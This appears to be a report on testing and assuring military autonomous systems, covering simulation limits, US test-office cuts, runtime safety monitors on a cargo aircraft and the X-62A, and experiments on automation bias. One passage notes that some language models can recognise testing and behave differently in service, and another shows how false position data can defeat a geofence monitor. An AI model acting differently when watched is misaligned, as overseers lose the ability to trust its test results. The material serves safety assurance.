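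Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch defence researcher, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023) that an enemy will try to act in ways the system has not been trained on. Van Diggelen suggested "red teaming", in which people outside the development team look for cases the developers missed. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, said that for any system "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". Lord Hamilton, a member of the committee, observed that some conventional weapons also fail in war, while others do better than expected.

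The difference is again one of degree, though Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, think it is large. They argue that people can generalise from tests with much less confidence when a weapon does complex tasks and responds to surroundings nobody can fully anticipate. A new environment may call for new tests, but nobody has a clear definition of "new". It might mean another country, another season or a different type of crate. Testers may also have to repeat trials with differently trained operators, because the result depends on how people use the software's output.

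### Simulation

A computer that simulated one landing a minute would finish 2,995 landings in about two days. It could also simulate a child on the pad without endangering anyone. Butler and Finelli noted that fast testing helps most with systems that make decisions rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years. They thought this was little use for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Fast testing looks more promising for choosing a landing site, which happens 500 times a year, although each choice depends on many camera frames.

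By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The limit was now whether people could trust the simulator and the "test oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result is right. A million simulated landings without a failure would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. Suppose that once in 500 landings, the real aircraft's rotors raise enough dust to hide a soldier, and the simulator does not include the dust. An aircraft that lands 500 times a year could then have one unsafe landing a year, and another billion simulated landings would not reveal the problem.

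Testers can check a simulator against real flights, but mainly for common events. If the simulator predicts that the aircraft will break off 40 landings in 500 and the real aircraft breaks off 43, the close match is encouraging, but it shows little about a failure expected once in 1,000 landings. To check that failure rate directly, testers would need thousands of real landings, and they built the simulator to avoid flying that many.

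The evidence that test predictions hold in service is modest. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial experience in which predictions from testing were later confirmed in operation, but this was for conventional software, with test cases that matched the inputs in service and fairly undemanding targets. It shows that the approach can work, but it is weak support for a simulator that draws soldiers for a neural network to find. The Ministry of Defence warns that AI may respond to different features of artificial data than a person would. A simulated soldier might look perfect to an engineer but have a crisp outline that never appears in real camera images. The network could learn to detect that outline and then miss real soldiers, despite finding every simulated one.

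The Ministry requires teams to analyse and deal with any differences between the test environment and the operational system, such as different computers or sensors. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a system built on one might behave differently in service. For the cargo aircraft, simulation is probably most useful for finding failures and choosing which real trials to run. A failure in the simulator may well reveal a real fault, but how much a clean run proves depends on how closely the simulator matches real conditions.

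### Covering the permitted conditions

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate the AI across the aircraft's whole operational design domain (the conditions in which it may fly), including the domain's boundaries and realistic unusual cases. Teams must also show that the AI behaves safely when conditions fall outside the domain. For example, an aircraft that may fly only in light wind will eventually meet a strong gust, so teams must test its response beforehand.

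Covering a condition is much easier than proving that the aircraft is safe in it. Under the restrictions suggested in the hazard analysis, the aircraft could meet all 243 remaining combinations of conditions in about six months. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 for every combination would take 299 landings in each, or 72,657 in all, which is 145 years of flying. A report of "100% coverage" may mean that the aircraft met each condition once.

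Testing difficult conditions heavily, to find failures, also makes trials less representative of service. Testers might make 100 of 300 trial landings in the dimmest permitted daylight, although only 1 service landing in 20 happens then. Suppose two of those 100 landings are unsafe and the other 200 are all safe. The raw rate of unsafe landings is 1 in 150. Weighted by how often each condition occurs in service, it is 1 in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but the raw rate alone makes the aircraft look worse than it is, and a reader who sees only the weighted rate may overlook that 1 landing in 50 is unsafe in poor light.

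### Keeping the test data separate

Test results can also mislead if a neural network was trained on the same images, because it may have memorised the answers. The Ministry of Defence therefore distinguishes three sets of data. Developers use training data to adjust the network and test data to decide when it is good enough. A separate team then uses verification data to check it.

The third set is needed because developers use the second to choose between versions, which makes a good score on it weaker evidence. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a person detector, all of which miss 1 person in 100, and tests each on a fresh set of 299 pictures. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 gets one. If the team picks that version and reports only its score, it will wrongly claim 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than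 1 person in 100. Testing that version on new pictures held by someone else would probably expose the mistake.

Splitting one collection into three is not always enough. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the next for verification, the network is tested on nearly the same image it was trained on. The Ministry asks teams to collect verification data separately where possible, and to include cases inside, on and beyond the edges of the permitted conditions. At the base, separate collection could mean filming on different days, with different soldiers and a different camera of the same type.

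Calder told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the behaviour of an AI component depends on how closely its training data, test data and real-life data correspond. Keeping training and test data separate prevents developers from testing a network on examples it was trained on. But if both sets were collected at the same airfield in sunny weather, the network can pass every test and still be useless in snow.

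### Operational testing in 2025 and 2026

In an operational test, the people who will use the equipment try it in conditions as close to service as possible. In the US, the Pentagon's independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests for major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after problems that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law.

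*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, is the main evidence on what followed. Its staffing table shows the testing office's authorised civilian posts falling from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rising to 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same audit but gives a starting figure of 126. The initial cut was therefore about two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on which starting figure is used. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

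The cuts also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, which quotes the audit, the remaining staff had no access to the central collection for roughly two months. Some of them had to oversee types of weapon they had no expertise in. GAO notes on its summary page that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but gave the remaining staff more work than they could handle.

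The fastest-moving weapons programmes get the least oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that oversight. The audit warns of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it doesn't find that any has. The published counts also cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many autonomous systems have lost an independent tester.

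The Pentagon described the reorganisation as a way to remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. But unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, had helped trigger the decision. According to the letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026. A defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

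Outsiders can now see less of the results as well. By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". POGO, an American watchdog group, found on 17 August that the files were still on the site without any links to them, and posted its own links. An enemy could learn from a report that a drone fails in heavy rain, but so could an allied duty holder who was about to buy one.

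The Pentagon's testing policies had weaknesses apart from the cuts. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers early, test repeatedly as a design develops and use "digital twins", computer models that mirror a particular system. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter to Hegseth, it had not acted on any of them by August 2026.

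In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's AI policy of November 2024 requires project teams to test the AI before it enters service, then monitor its performance and surroundings to check that it stays within the conditions in which they tested it. The policy does not create a counterpart to the Pentagon's test office, and its rules on verification set no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate. Teams must provide evidence that the testing was sufficient, but the rules don't define "sufficient". One team could offer 30 clean landings, which show a failure rate below about 1 in 10, and another could offer 3,000, so the duty holder has to know enough statistics to judge how much more the second result proves. The Ministry undertook to review the policy at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

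## Engineered limits on what the system can do

At 500 landings a year, the base would need six years of faultless trials to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings are unsafe. Engineers can also assume that the landing software will sometimes be wrong and build the aircraft so that the software's mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. If a separate device reliably keeps the aircraft away from the road, drivers are safe even when the software mistakes the road for a landing pad.

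### Limits outside the learned software

None of the limits in the table needs the landing software to be right, but each needs something else to work.

| Limit | At the invented base | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic ("geofence") | The aircraft may not cross the fence beside the road | Position measurement and braking |
| Time | Permission to fly expires after 20 minutes, and the aircraft must land | A clock, and a clear place to land |
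| Speed | The aircraft may not exceed 5 m/s when it is below 30 metres | Speed measurement and motor control |
| Separate arming | The rotors cannot start until a soldier turns a key beside the pad | A switch wired into the motor circuit |
| Loss of link | After five seconds without radio contact, the aircraft flies to an empty field | Navigation without the remote pilot |
| Termination | A separate radio receiver cuts power to the motors | The receiver, and empty ground below |
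| Runtime monitor | A separate computer takes over when the aircraft nears a limit | Sensors, predictions and a backup controller |

Separate arming is most useful for weapons. A switch can physically break the firing circuit, so software that has picked a target can't fire until a person closes the switch. A timer can reopen the switch after ten minutes, in case the weapon has left the area its commander intended.

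*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) called for safeguards and fail-safes, partly because autonomous systems lack the common sense that helps people notice faulty data. An attacker could feed an aircraft false positions or break into its software. A limit protects people much less if it runs on the same computer as the learned software, reads the same sensors and receives the same updates, because one fault or attack can then disable the limit and the learned software together.

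No accepted method can assure some kinds of AI, such as a controller that keeps learning in service. For these, *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) recommends narrowing the operating conditions, having simpler systems check critical decisions, and falling back to a safe shutdown or a more restricted mode. It advises against using such AI on its own for anything related to safety.

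### The Simplex architecture

A common design for a runtime monitor is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an untrusted controller that does the job well but that nobody can fully verify, a trusted backup controller, a monitor, and a switch. At the base, the landing software is the untrusted controller, and the backup is a short program that can only brake and hover. They would work together like this, many times a second:

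1. The landing software proposes a command, such as "fly towards the road at 20 m/s".
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the aircraft short of the fence from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
5. If it could not, the switch rejects the command and the backup brakes.

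The third step is the most important because a moving aircraft can't stop instantly. The switch has to act before the aircraft reaches the fence, while recovery is still possible, which depends on the aircraft's speed as well as its distance from the fence.

How freely the untrusted controller can act therefore depends on how much engineers can prove about the backup. If they have proved only that it can stop the aircraft from 10 m/s, the switch must reject any higher speed, even if the backup could handle it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this restriction for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system has several backups and recalculates, as conditions change, which states each one can recover from. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller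 was a neural network that had learned by copying examples.

The backup controller does not always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that relies on checks during operation instead. The system can keep the last complete plan that passed the safety check and follow it if no newer one passes. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the design prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands.

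Simplex works only for dangers that the monitor can measure. The monitor can enforce the fence with only a position receiver and a clock. To enforce "never land within 15 metres of a person", it has to detect people, which may take a second neural network with the same weaknesses as the first. Engineers can sometimes replace recognition with a cruder measurement. For example, the monitor could block landings while anything is crossing light beams around the pad, but it would then also block them for a stray dog.

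### Calculating the boundary

Suppose the cargo aircraft flies straight at the fence at 20 m/s. The monitor and motors take 0.5 seconds to respond, the aircraft brakes at 4 m/s², and its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres.

Distance before braking starts: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m

Braking distance: 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 m

Allowance for position error: 5 m

Total margin: 65 m

The backup must therefore take over when the aircraft appears to be 65 metres from the fence. At 10 m/s the margin is only 22.5 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A speed limit near the road is a simple way to make the geofence easier to enforce.

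The calculation fails if the position error exceeds 5 metres and nobody notices. The next table shows what happens when the aircraft is closer to the road than its receiver indicates.

| Position error | True distance to the fence at takeover | Speed when crossing the fence | Where the aircraft stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60 m | Does not cross | At the fence |
| 15 m | 50 m | 9 m/s | 10 m beyond it |
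| 25 m | 40 m | 13 m/s | 20 m beyond it |
| 65 m | 0 m | 20 m/s | 60 m beyond it |

In all four cases, the monitor, the switch and the brakes would have worked, and the aircraft's own log would show a perfect stop five metres inside the fence.

A second source of position data, such as radio beacons on the fence posts, could reveal the error. If the two positions differed by more than 5 metres, the aircraft would brake early. A second satellite receiver would be a poor choice, because false satellite signals could cause the same error in both receivers.

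### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The limit of this kind with the best service record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, which has a human pilot. The system compares the jet's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller, because the pilot may have blacked out under acceleration or lost track of which way is up. The U.S. Air Force describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out this way and survived because the system flew the jet clear of the ground.

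The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

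These figures count lives saved, but not crashes that happened despite the system or times when it pulled up needlessly, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But a dozen rescued pilots is much better evidence than a simulation.

The record may not carry over to learned software, because the protection a limit gives depends on how often it is needed. Suppose a monitor fails 2% of the times it is needed. If a pilot needs it once in ten years, it will let through one crash every 500 years on average. If a learned controller steers toward the ground once a month, the same monitor will let through a crash about every four years. Engineers therefore still need to care how good the learned software is after they fit a monitor.

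### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to fly under experimental control software. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Defense News (2024) puts the total at 21 by September 2023, when the trials had progressed to dogfights with a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, so the exact total is uncertain.)

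A set of automatic "safety trips" and a safety pilot guarded against a crash while the AI was flying. The Air Current reports that the trip system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The school did not change this system when it installed the AI. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that the risk in every test was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16".

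The other safeguard was the safety pilots, who could switch the AI off at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the AI's reliability. Even if the system had stayed the same throughout, 21 clean flights would show only that pilots would need to intervene in fewer than about 13 flights in 100, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The AI also may not have stayed well inside its limits even if the pilot never touched the switch, because the safety trips act without the pilot. To judge the AI, a duty holder would want to know how often those trips acted.

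The trials are evidence that old, well-understood limits can make it reasonable to fly software that nobody has proved safe. They are weaker evidence for the cargo aircraft, because the X-62A's final safeguard is a person in the cockpit. The cargo aircraft would have at most a remote pilot on a radio link, so its backup controller would have to finish the recovery alone.

Newer tests have given the AI harder tasks. In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported that AI agents on the X-62A had practised evading missiles after billions of simulated missions. The same project tried out software that checks whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation, which could reveal some of the gaps between simulation and reality. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used live infrared data to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne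 targets in eight flights in April 2026. A parallel programme tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no figures for how well those rules worked.

In July 2026, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch, and the kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged.

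### What a formal proof establishes

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that an aircraft will not cross a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a monitor of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other, but Guardrails blends their commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

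λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin and β sets how late the backup steps in. If h is in metres and β is 0.1, the backup contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 30 metres, 37% at 10 metres and 100% at zero.

The computer finds the margin h by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and speed. On the X-62A, this manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The margin is positive only if the aircraft would complete the turn while staying within every limit. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts within this safe region can never leave it, as long as it moves as the model predicts. The proof holds for almost any pilot commands, so it could apply to an AI pilot without anyone having to understand how that AI works.

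In September 2024, a human pilot tested the system by deliberately trying to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 tests, Guardrails kept the jet behind its geofence and within its altitude limits, which in one test were 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In an earlier experiment, a small multirotor, closer in type to the cargo aircraft than the jet is, was flying at over 100 km/h and stopped before reaching a geofence.

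The flights also exposed the model's simplifications. It treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes a simple control response. The real controls were more complicated, and the forces on the pilot exceeded their limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues describe every test as a success, which is fair for the geofence and altitude limits, but the overshoots show that a real aircraft can exceed a limit even when the model stays within it. In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly. No rule prevented this, because the proof covers only the limits that people have listed, usually after a hazard analysis.

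The equivalent proof for the cargo aircraft would show that it will not cross the fence if it brakes at 4 m/s² or better, responds within 0.5 seconds and knows its position to within 5 metres. If a full load and a tailwind reduced its braking to 3 m/s², it would need 82 metres to stop instead of 65, and could end up 17 metres beyond the fence. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would not apply because it assumes stronger braking.

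Even so, a conditional proof makes the duty holder's job much easier. The team can measure brakes, delays and receivers, much as engineers have long tested conventional equipment, instead of estimating how often a neural network will steer towards the road, which could take thousands of landings.

Testers can also attack the monitor without waiting for the AI to misbehave. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) planned to do this in a hypothetical flight test, using a scripted controller as well as the neural network. Testers can also take a monitor designed on a simple model and try it on a more realistic one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did this in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A controlled by a neural network.

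### When stopping is dangerous

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system enters a state where it can do little harm, usually by stopping. A lift can stop between floors without endangering its passengers, but a multirotor that stops its motors in the air falls on whatever is below.

Suppose, for example, that someone uses the base's termination system to cut the cargo aircraft's power when it is 80 metres up and flying towards the road at 20 m/s. The aircraft falls for about four seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels 81 metres forward. Adding the same delay and position error as before brings the required margin to 96 metres. If the operator waits until the aircraft reaches the 65-metre boundary, it could come down about 30 metres beyond the fence, among the cars that the system was meant to protect.

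A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, at least until it reaches a safe place. The cargo aircraft might have enough rotors to land gently after losing one, and a backup controller with its own battery and sensors. These additions increase weight, cost and the number of parts that can fail. A fixed-wing aeroplane has little choice but to keep flying after a fault, because it can't hover, which is why the X-62A's backup manoeuvre was a turn.

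The right response to a lost radio link also changes during a flight. If the link fails while soldiers are unloading the aircraft, the aircraft should keep its rotors off. If the aircraft is ten metres above a crowded pad, it should climb away. Over an empty field, it could simply land. Hovering until the link returns is sensible for a minute or two, but it uses up the charge needed to reach a clear site. Many runtime monitors do not check for the risk of running out of charge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they mainly prevent immediate problems such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its journey with its remaining resources. Operators of power stations face a similar choice, since shutting down safely may leave other people without electricity.

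False alarms make it harder to decide whether a safety monitor is worth having. Suppose the monitor wrongly orders an emergency landing in 1 of every 50 flights, and 1 emergency landing in 500 kills someone. At 500 flights a year, its false alarms would kill someone about once every 50 years. The monitor would be worth having if it prevented a death every ten years, but not if it prevented one every hundred. The U.S. Air Force therefore requires Auto GCAS to activate only when it has to act to prevent a collision with the ground.

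### Whether tight limits remove the military value

Military planners might object that limits like these defeat the purpose of autonomy. Hall argues that armed forces will need more autonomy for fast, contested operations with poor communications. If the cargo aircraft flies home whenever it loses its link, an enemy with a cheap jammer can stop every delivery. Jamming can also stop a weapon from arming if it needs a radio signal to do so.

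The objection is much weaker for limits on speed, height and position in ordinary use. If the landing pad is 20 metres from the fence, the aircraft can still reach it by slowing to about 9 m/s, which adds a few seconds to the delivery. The limits saved time on the X-62A. An official on one of the test programmes told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the safety trips let the team update an AI agent and fly it again within hours, without safety problems.

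Badly designed limits have drawbacks. Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to. Better backup manoeuvres would recover some of the airspace lost to early intervention, but would require more design work and more proof.

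Barker and colleagues suggest a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which operators start with narrow limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. This suits a cargo aircraft that flies every day better than a weapon that may not be used in realistic conditions until a war. A geofence also has a more obvious drawback for a weapon, because a target can drive out of the permitted area. Widening that area from a square five kilometres wide to one ten kilometres wide would let the weapon follow more targets, but it would also put four times as many civilians within reach if they were evenly spread.

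## Experiments on human supervision

Engineers cannot set a limit against every danger, and the usual answer to those that remain is to put a person in charge. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote US Navy Admiral Brad Cooper's statement that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control.

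Experimenters can test human supervision by giving people wrong advice from a machine and counting how often they accept it. People have accepted it from about one time in twelve to two times in three. The rate seems to depend largely on whether they can check the advice for themselves.

### Three ways to put a person in charge

People could supervise the aircraft at the invented base in three ways, each of which demands something different of them. A remote pilot could approve every landing, or watch the landings and cancel the bad ones. The duty holder could also set limits beforehand and leave the aircraft to work within them.

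| | Approving each action | Supervising with a veto | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the invented base | The aircraft waits until the pilot confirms the site | The aircraft lands unless the pilot cancels | The duty holder decides where, when and in what weather it may land |
| Time | Enough to examine every site | Enough to notice a problem and stop the descent | None during the landing, but perhaps weeks beforehand |
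| Information | A view of the site that does not come only from the software | A live view, and notice of what the aircraft will do next | Trial results, and a forecast of who will be nearby |
| Skill | Choosing a landing site | Staying alert and recognising rare faults | Predicting how the aircraft will behave in new conditions |
| Authority | Freedom to refuse | Freedom to cancel, and a control that works | Power to ground the aircraft |

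If the pilot is distracted or the radio fails, an aircraft that needs approval to land stays in the air, while one that lands unless the pilot vetoes it goes ahead and lands. Requiring approval is safer in this respect, but it takes up more of the pilot's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve each action start to rubber-stamp them as the number grows. It adds that people must be able to override the machine without harming their careers, even where managers measure them on throughput.

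*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides supervision into monitoring, which means looking for signs of trouble until the evidence seems strong enough to act on, and intervention, which means stopping or changing what the machine is doing. For example, a pilot with a perfect view but a broken radio can only monitor. If the radio works but the pilot's screen shows only the software's own map of the landing pad, the pilot can intervene but has no good way of knowing when to do so.

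The supervisor also needs to see the alternatives. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI tools can narrow a commander's options before the commander realises there was a choice. If the landing software displays only its preferred site, the pilot can reject that site without learning that there was an empty field nearby.

Setting limits in advance requires the least attention during the action but the most foresight. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood thinks it may be permissible for an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench without live supervision if it is confined to that trench and to a short period, because artillery crews who shell a trench also make no further judgements while the shells are falling. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a soldier in the trench may surrender, and limits on time and place would not protect that soldier.

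### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists studied these problems in the 1990s, mainly in aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people let an automated aid replace their own search for information, an excessive reliance that researchers call "automation bias". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that this bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the remote pilot does nothing about a child on the pad because no alarm has sounded. In an error of commission, the pilot approves a site because the software recommends it, although the child is visible on the screen.

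A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 good recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call "algorithm aversion". False alarms are one cause. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with a simulated uncrewed aircraft in which people responded less well to alerts from a system that often raised false ones. In another experiment, an aid that failed on easy targets lost people's trust even when it was perfect on difficult ones. Both too much and too little trust have contributed to deaths, through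 over-reliance on Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the rejection of a correct identification aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988.

Pilots have long had autopilots and alarms, so none of this is unique to autonomous systems. But autonomy makes checking a larger part of the job. Unlike the helicopter's pilot, who is busy flying the aircraft, the remote pilot spends most of the day watching software work correctly.

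### Civilians who followed a machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

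People changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. After adjustment for other differences, it was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25% among those in between, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

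The pattern is plausible, but the switches counted include changes to a correct answer as well as errors. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear picture. That is barely better than guessing, so it was sensible for them to take advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 civilian participants. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

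The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

These are very large effects, but the task was close to a worst case. The evidence had vanished from the screen, and nobody told participants whether their earlier answers had been right. People seem to defer most when they have so little to check against. Participants who kept their answers had been more confident at the start than those who changed them (about 66% against 49% in the first experiment).

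### Cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were also under 26 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%. Both figures adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI.)

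Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the test in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. In both groups, people failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of the AI rounds analysed, although some may have been sure of their first answer.

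In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if the stranger was clearly hostile. Some clips had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference.

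Participants' decisions left plenty of room for the labels to help. In one set of clips, the statistical model implies that participants decided correctly more than 90% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 30% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. Dobos and colleagues suspect that participants ignored the labels partly because the briefing had warned of possible labelling errors. The estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants, and the labels could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

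*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the biggest military sample and reports two experiments using a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, and there was strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives an insider's account of what appears to be the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on the same kind of information from an AI, and the researchers found no automation bias.

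This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests, but weaker evidence that they supervise well. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the difference. Willingness to approve a strike is also not a measure of accuracy, since someone who rejected half of all recommendations at random would show no automation bias either.

### Long watches and sudden takeovers

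Most of these tasks took minutes, but a supervisor may have to watch a screen for hours. Smith and colleagues studied 36 active-duty American personnel with formal training in searching sonar images of the seabed for threats such as mines. Each did four sessions of up to three hours while staying awake for roughly 24 hours. In three of the sessions, a machine circled likely targets, and some of its circles were wrong.

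The machine made almost no difference to how many targets rested participants found, 79.4% with it and 78.7% without. After a night awake, they still found 78.3% with its help. But when rested, they accepted about 27% of the machine's false circles and rejected about 22% of its correct ones. As they tired, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

The stable hit rate does not prove that the machine protected the participants from fatigue, because nobody did a night session without it. Each session also contained ten targets, whereas real crews sometimes search an entire area and find nothing. Such a search is closer to the remote pilot's job and probably harder.

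In a sudden takeover, a person who has not been controlling the machine must understand the situation and act at once. Most research on this concerns drivers of partly automated cars. Horowitz and Kahn, Dobos and Smith all gave participants their task from the start, so their experiments did not test sudden takeover.

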